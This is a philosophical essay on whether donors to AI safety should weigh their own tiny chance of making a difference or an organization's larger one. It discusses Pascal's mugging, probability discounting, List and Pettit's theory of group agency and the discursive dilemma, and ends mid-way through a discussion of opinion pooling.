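# Foundations and research organizations as agents with their own probability of success

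## Why it matters whose chance is counted

Foundations, laboratories and research communities often have a far better chance of affecting a large event than any one person who funds them or works in them. A foundation with a billion dollars can pay for much of a research field, while a donor with ten thousand dollars can pay for a small part of one project. Philosophers have asked what follows from this difference, often when discussing existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one possible cause, and AI safety is the work of reducing that risk. Suppose a donor's gift has one chance in ten billion of preventing the catastrophe, and the organization she gives to has one chance in a hundred thousand. It is not obvious whether she should base her decision on her gift's chance or the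 organization's.

An organization's chance is the probability of a good outcome if the organization carries out its plan, minus the probability of that outcome if it does nothing. A person's marginal chance is how much that person's act changes the probability, given what everyone else does. Whether the difference between the two matters depends first on how one thinks people should treat very small probabilities.

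### Expected value and very small probabilities

Standard decision theory ranks options by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. The probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

The rule is hard to accept when a prize is enormous but very unlikely. In Pascal's mugging, a case the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to repay it with a thousand quadrillion happy days. The victim is almost sure that the stranger is lying, but as long as the victim gives the promise some credence, the stranger can keep raising the offer until the expected value of paying is positive. The victim can't easily set that credence at exactly zero because, as Kosonen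 (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a person who starts at zero and updates in the standard way stays at zero whatever evidence arrives.

The general view behind the mugging is what philosophers call fanaticism. It is the view that no matter how good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of another outcome is better if that outcome is good enough. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) gives a case without magic. A man in a pub claims that a secret group is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery that makes his favorite ale also develops vaccines but is about to lose its electricity because it is £2 short. He asks Pascal to buy him a pint, which might save humanity.

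There are several ways to refuse Pascal's mugger. One is to limit how good an outcome can be. Another, proposed in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), is to keep classical decision theory and appeal to rival muggers, by analogy with the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. A third is probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when deciding. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and its defenders have never agreed on the threshold. Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000, roughly the probability that a 56-year-old man of his time would die within the day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a present-day defender, uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself and considers the choice subjective, within reason.

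### A $10,000 gift and a $1 billion program

Kosonen asks whether discounting defeats longtermism, the view that possible effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions. She borrows an imaginary donor, Shivani, from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021). Shivani has $10,000. A charity that distributes bednets against malaria saves a life for a little over $4,000, so her money would save about 2.5 lives. Her alternative is to fund AI safety, for which the calculation follows.

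- The risk of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years is 0.1%, or 0.001.
- Spending $1 billion removes 1% of that risk: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.
- Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. Her share of the reduction is 0.00001 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

Greaves and MacAskill chose both inputs, and they write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. They report that expert judgment tends to put the risk at 1–10% and use 0.1% as a deliberately low figure; the 1% cut in risk per billion dollars is their own estimate. The results are illustrations, not measurements. With a risk of 5%, the median answer in a 2018 survey of AI researchers, the billion dollars gives a chance of 1 in 2,000 and Shivani's gift 1 in 200 million. The ratio between the two chances is the same whatever the inputs, because it equals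 the ratio of the two budgets.

Of the causes Kosonen considers, AI safety is also the most favorable for a small donor. The same $10,000 lowers the probability of an extinction-level pandemic by about 1 in 50 trillion, and that of extinction by asteroid by about 1 in 33,000 trillion.

### The No Difference Argument

For someone who discounts small probabilities, Shivani's 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a reason to buy bednets. Kosonen distinguishes three cases. The catastrophe may happen whether or not Shivani gives to AI safety (probability about 0.001), it may fail to happen either way (about 0.999), or it may happen only if she doesn't give (1 in 10 billion). If she ignores the last case, the only one in which her gift matters, giving to AI safety is no better than doing nothing (or better only as a tie-breaker), while bednets still save lives. Kosonen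 calls this the No Difference Argument, and in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she judged it the strongest of the three arguments from discounting that she examines.

The argument would hold even if the catastrophe were much more likely. If its probability rose from 0.001 to 0.5, Shivani would still ignore her own effect as long as that effect stayed at 1 in 10 billion.

Kosonen first tests the rule that Shivani would have to follow, and finds that it can send a donor round in circles. Take a donor who ignores any difference of less than 2 percentage points (an absurd threshold, but it keeps the sums easy) and who faces a 5% risk of catastrophe. She has three options:

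- pure AI safety work, which lowers the risk to 3%;
- a mixed program, which lowers it to 4% and saves one life now;
- bednets, which leave it at 5% and save two lives now.

If she compares the options two at a time, pure safety work beats bednets because a difference of two points is large enough to count. Bednets beat the mixed program because a one-point difference is too small to count, and bednets save two lives rather than one. But the mixed program beats pure safety work, since the difference is again only one point and the mixed program saves one life rather than none. The rankings form a circle because the rule counts a two-point difference but ignores each of the one-point differences that make it up. Other versions of the rule avoid the circle but have other faults, such as ranking one option above another that is at least as good in every event and better in some. Kosonen allows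 that a defender might yet find a better version, so she also gives a more general reply.

### The asteroid and the collective

Her reply uses a case in which several people, instead of one, divide a large chance into small ones. An asteroid is heading for Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. There are many defense systems, each of which costs a little to use and has only a tiny probability of hitting the asteroid. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed.

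In an example with numbers that are not Kosonen's, a million systems each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the probability of at least one hit is above 99%. But if every crew ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, each concludes that firing has a downside and no benefit worth counting, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

This is an each-we dilemma, a term from Derek Parfit's 1984 work for cases where each person does best by a theory's standard but all together do worse by the same standard. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, the trouble comes from people wanting different things, whereas the crews here may all be unselfish and want the same outcome. People who maximize expected value have a standard answer in such cases, which they also give about voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but if it does, it affects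 millions of people, so the expected benefit can be large. Someone who sets the small probability to zero can't use this answer.

Kosonen concludes that a discounter who wants to avoid each-we dilemmas must accept a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. Under this principle, one ought to take other people's choices into account and ask whether the collective has a non-negligible probability of making a difference. She leaves open exactly how to apply it. Perhaps people should set their thresholds low enough that these dilemmas do not arise, or perhaps they should evaluate everyone's choices together, so that nobody should discount if the total probability is above the threshold.

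The principle does not give people a reason to pay the mugger. Even if a vast number of people pay him, their chances do not add up, because they all depend on whether he has magical powers, and in all likelihood everyone loses. The asteroid crews' chances do add up, because one crew can hit where another misses. AI safety donors resemble the crews only to the extent that their contributions can succeed separately. Dividing the effect of $1 billion evenly among 100,000 gifts assumes that they can, or something close to it.

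Kosonen argues that the No Difference Argument fails whether or not Collective Difference-Making is right, so discounting does not defeat longtermism. If the principle is right, Shivani should consider what she and the other donors can do together, and a 1 in 100,000 reduction for $1 billion seems to Kosonen large enough to count. If it is wrong, discounting leads to each-we dilemmas and is itself implausible.

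Neither half is quite secure. A collective chance of 1 in 100,000 is still below Buffon's threshold, though Kosonen can fairly answer that the inputs are conservative and that a 5% risk would raise the chance well above it. On the other half, a defender of discounting might accept each-we dilemmas. Parfit found them in common-sense morality, under which parents should put their own children first, and most people have not given that up. The principle also needs a justification, and Kosonen lists several candidates along with some problems, such as deciding whose choices belong in the sum. Still, her argument shows that a discounter must do more than point out that one person's chance is small.

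### The level of risk and the chance of averting it

A similar dispute goes on in less formal writing about AI. Critics sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, and supporters sometimes reply that it cannot be one because "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high. Thornley rejects this reply in the post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026).

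Thornley asks the reader to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet, and you think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he can do it. The probability of hell is 50%, yet this is plainly a mugging. The probability that matters is your chance of averting the bad outcome, and the level of risk only sets a ceiling on it. Thornley does not conclude that people should leave AI safety alone, because he thinks an individual's chance is high enough. He guesses that most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI laboratories, but this argument from social distance would need much more support to yield a number.

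One reader replied that people who cite a high p(doom) are often asking what society, or the United States government, should do, rather than discussing a personal choice. It is much easier to grant that a government could reduce a high risk a good deal, and the exchange ended in agreement that this step may be left unstated when the argument is about a government. For an individual, the step is too doubtful to leave out. The distinction helps with arguments such as the one in Chappell's *The basic argument for AI safety* (2026), which has the premise that "we" should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment, and counts even a 1% chance as credible. That premise is reasonable for a society, but a particular graduate student cannot infer from it what her own work would change.

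Another reader made a point close to Kosonen's. The reader changed the alley story so that a huge number of such actions are available, each with a tiny effect, and together they are certain to do enough good to far outweigh the sacrifices they require. If people refused each action because they worried about mugging, they would take none of them, and everyone would end up in hell. The reader thought this showed that the worry is mistaken wherever many small contributions add up to a large change in p(doom), but granted that a choice humanity makes as a whole is not quite the same as one person's choice.

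According to another comment on the post, AI safety work by individuals or organizations can also backfire, and people in the field disagree about which projects make a catastrophe more likely. The relevant number is therefore the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one, and a larger budget increases both chances.

### When the choice of unit matters

Counting Shivani's chance or the billion-dollar program's makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected value, so long as the costs grow along with the chance. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future people is 100 trillion.

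| | Shivani | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Chance of preventing the catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected future lives | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Lives that bednets would save for the same money | 2.5 | 250,000 |
| Ratio | 4,000 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |

Greaves and MacAskill make the same argument in words. A donor with a smaller budget can do proportionally less to reduce existential risk, but she can also do proportionally less good in the short term, so the comparison between the two doesn't change. They call this argument naive but "approximately correct". It would fail if small gifts achieved less than their proportional share, as they would if a project needed a minimum sum before it did any good. They think it more likely that the first dollars do the most good, which would favor the small donor.

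It is a mistake to change one row of the table and not the others. If a donor compares the program's 1 in 100,000 chance of success with her own $10,000 gift, the gift looks 100,000 times better than it is. Belonging to a group doesn't justify that comparison. For someone who maximizes expected value, the program's higher chance of success doesn't make the gift more worthwhile once the program's higher cost is counted too.

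For someone who ignores small chances, the decision can depend on whose chance is counted. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, each dollar buys a 1 in 100 trillion chance of success, so one can calculate how much an agent must spend before its chance reaches a given threshold.

| Threshold | Spending needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | about $690 million |
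| 1 in a million | $100 million |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents |

The large sums assume that the last dollar does as much as the first, so they are probably too low. With Monton's threshold, it hardly matters whose chance is counted, because nearly any gift passes. With Condorcet's, Shivani's $10,000 counts for nothing on its own, but a billion-dollar program that includes it passes. The difference comes from the amount of money rather than the number of people involved, since a single billionaire could also pass Condorcet's threshold.

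Lewis (2023), in *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes the table's 1 in a million as a level safely outside the range of Pascal's mugging. People routinely guard against risks of that size. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never meet, and any one rehearsal lowers the chance of a crash only minutely. But Lewis also notes that a joint effort everyone approves of can be divided so finely that each part's chance of making a difference falls below that level. Time can be divided in the same way. The Effective Altruism Forum's article on *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 per century, which is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Anyone who discounts small probabilities therefore needs a principled way to choose the unit, and an organization with its own budget and plan is a natural candidate.

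Counting an organization's chance of success instead of a single donor's does not answer every objection. Some critics think it is fanatical to act on even the larger probability. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper illustrates this worry with society spending $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance, when the money could help many people now with near-certainty. Others object less to how small a probability is than to how weak the evidence for it is. In a comment on Lewis's post, Richard Chappell suggests that a tiny probability is acceptable if good evidence supports it, as with asteroid statistics, and suspect if someone more or less made it up. By that test, an organization's probability is no more acceptable than its donors', since Shivani's 1 in 10 billion is only a fraction of the probability guessed for the full $1 billion.

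A donor or researcher who discounts small chances, and who hopes to rely on a larger one, needs to know whose chance it is. Kosonen's collective is loose. In the thesis it is Shivani and "all the other agents", and in the interview her example is the effective altruism movement, which has no single budget and no body that decides for everyone in it. A foundation or a laboratory is more definite, but a member who wants to rely on its chance of success still faces three questions. Is the organization an agent, with its own aims and the means to act on them, or only a name for what many people do separately? If it is an agent, does it have a probability of success that is distinct from the various opinions of its staff? And if it does, may a member use that probability instead of his or her own when deciding what to do?

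## What makes an organization an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organizations are group agents, which means that they have beliefs and goals of their own, arrive at them by their own procedures, and act on them. On this view, talk of a foundation's beliefs or a laboratory's goals can be literally true, whereas calling the bond market nervous is only a figure of speech.

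### List and Pettit's conditions

List and Pettit define an agent by three features, which Moen sets out in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) before criticizing their view. An agent has states that represent the world (beliefs about its surroundings), states that motivate it (goals for how things should be), and the capacity to act on its surroundings to achieve its goals in light of its beliefs.

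The definition doesn't require a brain or consciousness, so a simple machine can meet it. List and Pettit's example is a robot that keeps the objects on a table upright. When its sensors detect that a bottle has fallen over, it moves to the bottle and stands it up. In a foundation, the risk assessments behind its grants might serve as its beliefs and its charter as its goals, while its staff act on them.

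According to Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), List and Pettit also say that an agent's beliefs must be as true as it can manage, that its beliefs and goals must be consistent with one another, and that it must act as they require. The agent can sometimes fail as long as it is reliable in normal conditions, so the robot still qualifies if it misjudges a bottle in poor light or knocks a glass onto the floor.

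### Acting together once

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) denies that people make up a group agent just because they share an aim and a plan and act jointly. Its example is a group of strangers on a beach who rescue a drowning child by forming a chain into the water, since none of them can reach her alone.

His reason is that nothing about the group determines what it would do in other circumstances. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, one could only guess what plan these helpful people would make. A company, a church or a club, by contrast, has something like a plan for making plans. Its procedures determine, at least roughly, how it would pursue its purposes in new situations, and they keep working when members are replaced. The organization must be able to revise its beliefs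 and conduct as circumstances change, but it doesn't have to last long.

Pettit requires an organization's members to play their own parts knowingly and accept that others will play theirs. This separates a human group agent from a beehive, where the insects' behavior combines more or less mechanically. The members don't have to share the organization's goals. A worker may go along only for the wage, and perhaps even unwillingly, because the alternative is starvation. By this standard, an accountant who doesn't care about an AI laboratory's mission can still be part of the agent.

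The members also need to know which goals and beliefs they are supposed to act on. The simplest arrangement, which Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes, is to appoint a spokesperson and follow what he or she says. Because the members have agreed to do so, the spokesperson's announcement creates the group's position rather than reporting one it already held. Pettit thinks this is why organizations are well placed to make commitments. A foundation that announces a five-year grant and then fails to pay it can't plead, as a person could, that it misread its own intentions. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* treats such dealings with others, including contracts, as the only evidence that can establish in practice that a group is an agent.

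A group with a single spokesperson is a doubtful example of a group agent, though. If one person decides everything, the group's beliefs and goals are that person's, and it may be more accurate to describe the group as one powerful individual with many helpers. Foundations controlled by a single founder raise this doubt. Hobbes's other proposal, that the members follow the majority on every question, seems a fair way to speak for everyone but has a flaw that is central to List and Pettit's theory.

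### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a three-member grant board funds a project only if (p) the project would work and (q) nobody else would pay for it. The members, Alice, Ben and Carla, have read the same application and disagree about it.

| | p: the project would work | q: nobody else would pay | Fund the project (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
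| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members accept p, two accept q, and two reject the grant, so the majority views are inconsistent even though each member's own answers are consistent. A board that adopted all three majority views would have to tell the applicant that the project meets both conditions but doesn't qualify.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) presents what he calls the discursive dilemma as a general version of the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A majority may find for the plaintiff on each point the claim depends on, while a different majority would dismiss the claim.

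A rough calculation suggests that the clash need not be rare. If each board member independently has a 50% chance of accepting each premise, the three can vote in 64 equally likely ways, and 6 of them (about 9%) produce the clash. On a very large board, the same assumptions give about 25%. Board members discuss applications and rely on the same evidence, so the true rate could be quite different.

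It would not help to replace majority voting with, say, a rule that requires unanimity. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble affects every procedure that meets three conditions:

- it works for any consistent set of views that each member may hold;
- it gives every member's judgments equal weight;
- its verdict on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

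No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts. The grant board shows why. Two members accept p, two accept q, and two accept that p and q are not both true. Under the second and third conditions, the support of two members must have the same effect on all three propositions. If two are enough, the board accepts all three, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the board rejects all three. It must then hold that the project would not work, that somebody else would pay, and that p and q are both true, which is also a contradiction.

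### How the board can reach a decision

The board can avoid the contradiction by giving up the third condition and letting its verdict on one proposition depend on its verdicts on others. Under a premise-based procedure, the members vote only on p and q, and the board accepts whatever follows from the results. Here the board accepts both p and q and so funds the project, although two of its three members, Ben and Carla, think it should not.

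Under a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on whether to fund the project, and the majority votes no. To be consistent, the board must then conclude that at least one condition fails, but the vote doesn't settle which. If it tells the applicant that the project would not work, or that somebody else would pay for it, it gives a reason that two of its three members think is false. It can also decline to give a reason, but List and Pettit expect an agent to have beliefs about the grounds for its decisions, and the premise-based procedure is better at providing them.

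The board could also take the propositions in a fixed order and let earlier verdicts bind later ones. If it votes on p, then q, then the grant, it funds the project. If it votes on the grant first, it rejects it. If it then votes on p, it accepts that the project would work, so it must conclude that somebody else would pay. If it votes on q instead, it must conclude that the project would not work. The order of voting therefore changes the board's views even though no member's opinions change.

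Pettit favors a less mechanical method, in which the members vote on each question as it comes up, compare the result with their earlier votes, and discuss any contradiction. Alice, Ben and Carla would accept p, accept q, reject the grant, and then see that they had to reopen one of the three votes. They could reverse any of the three results. If nobody is willing to change a vote, the group has failed as an agent on this matter and may have to dissolve.

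A board can even adopt a view that all of its members reject. Moen takes an abstract example of this from a 2007 paper by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, and the same thing could easily happen at a foundation. A foundation might fund only projects that would work and that nobody else would pay for, with a scientific panel deciding the first question and a finance panel the second. The scientists think a project would work but that other funders would support it. The finance panel thinks nobody else would pay but that the project would fail. Everyone on both panels therefore opposes the grant, but the foundation follows each panel on its own subject, so it accepts both premises and pays.

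The foundation may well be right to fund the project even though every panel member opposes it. Moen treats this as a malfunction, since competent people who all agree are probably right. But each panel here is competent on only one of the two questions, and its members oppose the grant because of their opinions on the other.

### What List and Pettit infer

In the grant board example, "what the board thinks" can mean either an aggregate attitude or a corporate attitude. An aggregate attitude is a statistical summary of the members' opinions, such as that two-thirds of them oppose a grant. A corporate attitude is a belief or goal that the group agent itself holds and acts on. Under the premise-based procedure, the board's corporate attitude is that the project deserves funding, while the aggregate attitude is that it doesn't.

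List and Pettit infer that a group's attitude to a proposition cannot be determined from its members' attitudes to that proposition alone. In Pettit's phrase, the group has a mind of its own. Asking each member whether the board should fund the project is not enough to find out whether the board thinks it should. One also has to know what the members think about p and q, and which procedure the board uses.

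List and Pettit hold that a group consists of its members and the way they work together, so they do not treat the board as something separate from the three people on it. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. Anyone who knew all the members' judgments, the procedure, and how the members would apply it could work out the board's judgments. This makes it less clear what List and Pettit mean when they say that group agents are real and not reducible to individuals, and most of their critics attack that part of the theory.

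### Whether group minds are a manner of speaking

Long before this debate, the philosopher Anthony Quinton called talk of group agents "plainly metaphorical". He thought that saying a company believes something is an indirect way of saying that its members believe it, much as "Paris is in mourning" means that Parisians are.

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) replies to Quinton and to two related views. One, which he finds in Hobbes, is that a group's agency really belongs to whoever speaks for it, whether one person or a majority. The other is that group agents are a modeling device, as when scholars of international relations write that one country "wants" to cut its defense budget and "believes" that its neighbor will do the same. These scholars usually don't think a country is literally an agent, and they assume a more detailed theory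 would mention only individuals.

The discursive dilemma is a good answer to Quinton. When the grant board funds the project, "the board thinks this deserves funding" can't be shorthand for what its members think, because most of them think the opposite. The dilemma also answers the majority version of Hobbes's view, since the majority's opinions may contradict each other and nobody can act on a contradiction. Even Moen, who thinks group agency is a fiction, accepts that a group's attitudes are not always simple sums of its members' attitudes.

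The dilemma is a weaker objection to the third view. Moen appeals to parsimony, the principle that one should attribute no more mind to a system than is needed to explain what it does, and he thinks that individuals' minds are enough. Somebody chose the board's procedure, and whoever decides which propositions come up for a vote and in what order can determine the result, as the three orders of voting above show. When the members resolve a contradiction through discussion, they do all the thinking themselves. List and Pettit would agree with that, but would add that the members are thinking about what the board should hold, given what it has already said, and that this can differ from what any of them would hold alone. Both sides can describe the meeting in the same way, but they disagree about whether an explanation that leaves out the board's own attitudes misses anything.

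### Whether the argument from the dilemma is valid

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), from *Episteme*'s symposium on List and Pettit's book, makes a more technical objection. It disputes the step from the dilemma to the claim that facts about groups do not readily reduce to facts about individuals. List and Pettit base that step on two observations. Group agents must often believe things that few of their members personally believe, and a group's belief in one proposition often depends on the members' attitudes to different propositions. According to the paper, the conclusion follows from neither observation, and the second is ambiguous and has no bearing on reducibility in the only sense in which it is true.

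The reply to the first observation is that a person can accept a proposition without believing it. After the premise-based vote, Ben still believes that the project should not get the money, but he may accept, for the board's purposes, that it should, and so may Carla. The board's belief that the project deserves funding could then consist in the members' acceptance of that same proposition. On this account, one can determine the group's view on each proposition from whether its members accept it, which is a weaker attitude than personal belief. List and Pettit's proof concerns the members' judgments and doesn't rule this out. Theories of this kind are common in work on joint belief, and the paper criticizes *Group Agency* for never discussing them.

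Ben accepts the grant because the procedure has already made it the board's position. Defenders of List and Pettit can therefore argue that his acceptance is a result of the board's view, not what the view consists in. Pettit's account also suggests that members go along with a way of reaching decisions rather than with each decision separately. A member who missed the meeting and never read the minutes has no attitude to this grant, yet the board has still approved it. A critic could reply that she is at least disposed to accept whatever the board decides. That is plausible, but what she is disposed to accept then depends on the board's procedure.

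Even if the objection succeeds, group agents may still be real. As the paper's title indicates, one can be a realist about them and still think that facts about individuals are enough to account for them, just as facts about trees are enough to account for a forest. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, goes further and rejects the revived view that group agency is irreducible, arguing that List and Pettit's case depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine what a group intends. Neither criticism affects the narrower result that a board can hold a position most of its members believe is wrong.

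### Members who vote strategically

In the examples so far, the members voted honestly. Moen's main objection is that they often have a reason not to. Ben thinks that the project would work but that another funder would pay, so he doesn't want the board to support it. Under the premise-based procedure, honest votes lead to a grant. But if Ben votes against p, the board rejects p by two votes to one and the project gets no money. The board's official view is then that the project would not work, although two of its three members think it would.

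Moen finds this damaging because of the theory of agency he shares with List and Pettit, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance toward something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do that. For example, the practical way to play against a chess computer is to treat it as an opponent that wants to win, because calculating its next move from the state of its circuits would be hopeless. On this theory, a system is an agent if the intentional stance explains and predicts its behavior better than any alternative.

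The grant board had no evidence that the project was weak when it rejected p, but an outsider who takes the intentional stance toward the board will suppose that such evidence led to the rejection. The outsider can make sense of the verdict only by looking at Ben, and Moen concludes that in such cases the board is better understood as a collection of agents than as one agent.

Moen's own example is a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them don't think the party should therefore support cuts in emissions, so they deny the science to make sure it won't. The example is weaker than it looks, because those two are already a majority against the second premise, so honest votes would also have kept the party from supporting the cuts. Their lie only protects them in case somebody changes sides, whereas Ben's lie on the grant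 board changes the decision.

List and Pettit knew about this problem and offer their own version, in which everyone believes p but votes against it because each expects the others to do so and wants to conform. They propose designing organizations in which honesty is in members' interest. A voting procedure gives members no reason to lie if it treats each proposition independently and if additional support for a proposition can never change the group's answer from yes to no. A premise-based vote can meet this standard when members care mainly about getting the reasons right, and a conclusion-based vote can when they care mainly about the outcome. If the members' concerns don't suit the procedure, the organization can try to change those concerns, for example by building a culture in which people earn respect for stating their honest views.

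Moen replies that this makes group agency an ideal, since List and Pettit admit that such a culture is hard to achieve but say their theory should work for real people who behave strategically. He considers the objection that individuals deceive themselves too. His example is Linda, who ignores the evidence on climate change because she doesn't want to consume less. But he points out that Linda doesn't contain smaller agents who accept the evidence and vote against it to get their way, so he thinks groups have a source of false beliefs that individuals lack.

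This is a good reason to expect less consistency from an organization than from a person, but it doesn't show that the organization's own views are useless for prediction. Suppose the project's applicant returns a year later with proof that no other funder is interested. If a program officer handles the application and has to follow the board's recorded judgment that the project would not work, she will turn it down. Someone who knew only the members' private opinions would predict the wrong outcome, because two of the three thought the project would work. But if the application goes back to the board for a new vote, it is safer to base the prediction on what Ben wants. An organization's views are more useful for prediction when staff are carrying out settled positions than when members are still fighting over them. Moen doesn't claim that the intentional stance never works for groups.

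### A real agent or a useful description

The strong claim about organizational agency is that an organization can be a real agent over and above its members, with attitudes that do not reduce to theirs. The weak claim is that attributing beliefs and goals to an organization is often a useful way to predict what it will do. Dennett's theory brings the two claims closer together because it counts a system as an agent whenever this kind of prediction works better than any other. Someone who accepts the theory has a case for the strong claim if they find organizations whose behavior is harder to predict by looking at individuals. Someone who thinks that agency requires consciousness, or that a full account of the individuals always predicts at least as well, can accept the weak claim without the strong one.

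Most questions about an organization's probability of success can be answered without the strong claim, and estimating that probability hardly requires treating the organization as an agent. The strangers on the beach had some chance of saving the child by forming a chain, and an observer could have estimated that chance without deciding whether they were a group agent.

A foundation needs more than this before we can say that it assigns a probability to its own success, or ask whether it should ignore small chances. It needs a procedure that gives it a position of its own, which its staff then act on, as the premise-based vote gave the grant board a position on the project. Whether such a procedure can handle credences, and not only yes-or-no judgments, is a further problem. The weak claim is enough here if the foundation actually has such a procedure. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* allows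 for organizations with positions of their own, and even Moen can treat those positions as a useful fiction.

The strong claim, that an organization is literally an agent, would not settle whether a member should reason with the organization's chance of success instead of her own. On Pettit's account, people can belong to a group agent without sharing its goals, and can even belong unwillingly. So even if a laboratory is an agent with good reasons to pursue a plan, the people who work there may not have those reasons themselves.

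## How an organization can hold a probability

A foundation that wants to weigh its chance of success needs a single credence in success, but its staff will usually have several. Suppose three program officers are considering a research program that will succeed only if the researchers find a method that works (claim A) and laboratories are willing to use it (claim B). Each officer thinks the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change how likely the other is. Each therefore multiplies their own credences in A and B to get a credence in success.

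| | A | B | Success (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Officer 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Officer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |

The officers' average credence in success is 0.143, though no single officer holds that credence. Whether the foundation holds it depends on how the foundation uses it.

### Aggregate, common and corporate credences

List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, adds a third kind, common attitudes, to the aggregate and corporate attitudes that the grant board illustrated.

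List gives a group's average credence as an example of an aggregate attitude. Such an attitude exists only relative to a rule for combining individual attitudes. The officers' mean credence in success is 0.143 and their median is 0.09, and neither is more truly "the" aggregate. An observer can calculate an average even for unconnected people, such as everyone born in 1990. List also counts market prices as aggregate attitudes. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the candidate wins, so an observer can treat a price of 60 cents as the market's credence of 0.6. A foundation could run such a market among its staff and ignore the price.

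An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe the others hold it, and so on. The three officers have no common credence in success because they disagree. Common attitudes help people coordinate, and List points out that a mistaken belief that an attitude is common can have the same effect. For example, every researcher at a laboratory might privately put the risk of an accident at 20% but think that their colleagues put it at 1%, and they might all then act as if the risk were small.

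A group agent acts on its corporate attitudes, so only a corporate credence would be the organization's own. If the foundation calculates the value of its grants using a 0.143 chance of success and decides accordingly, its credence is 0.143, although no officer shares it. If it uses 0.25 because a committee settled on that figure, its credence is 0.25, even if most of the staff have never heard of the number. List notes that a state can similarly act on beliefs its intelligence services have formed about matters most citizens have never thought about.

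An average can therefore become an organization's credence if the organization has a procedure for calculating it and acts on the result. It then has to meet a higher standard than a summary of many people's opinions, which can be incoherent without anyone having made a mistake. List thinks we have no reason to call a group an agent unless its attitudes are at least roughly rational. Rational credences are usually required to obey the laws of probability and to change in the standard way when new evidence arrives.

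### Linear and geometric pools

An opinion pool is a rule that turns several people's credences into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a consensus, in which members adopt the pooled credences as their own, from a compromise, in which they keep their own credences and use the pooled ones only when acting for the group. A compromise is enough for an organization, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, think compromises can represent the attitudes of group agents.

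The linear pool is a weighted average. If P₁(A) is the first member's credence in A, P₂(A) the second's, and so on, the group's credence is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. Equal weights of 1/3 give the averages in the officers' table.

The geometric pool multiplies instead of adding, and it works with complete possibilities rather than single claims. The officers face four possibilities: A and B are both true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The group's credence in a possibility x is

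P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where c is whatever number makes the results for all the possibilities add up to 1. For three officers with equal weights, this means taking the cube root of the product of their credences in each possibility and then rescaling.

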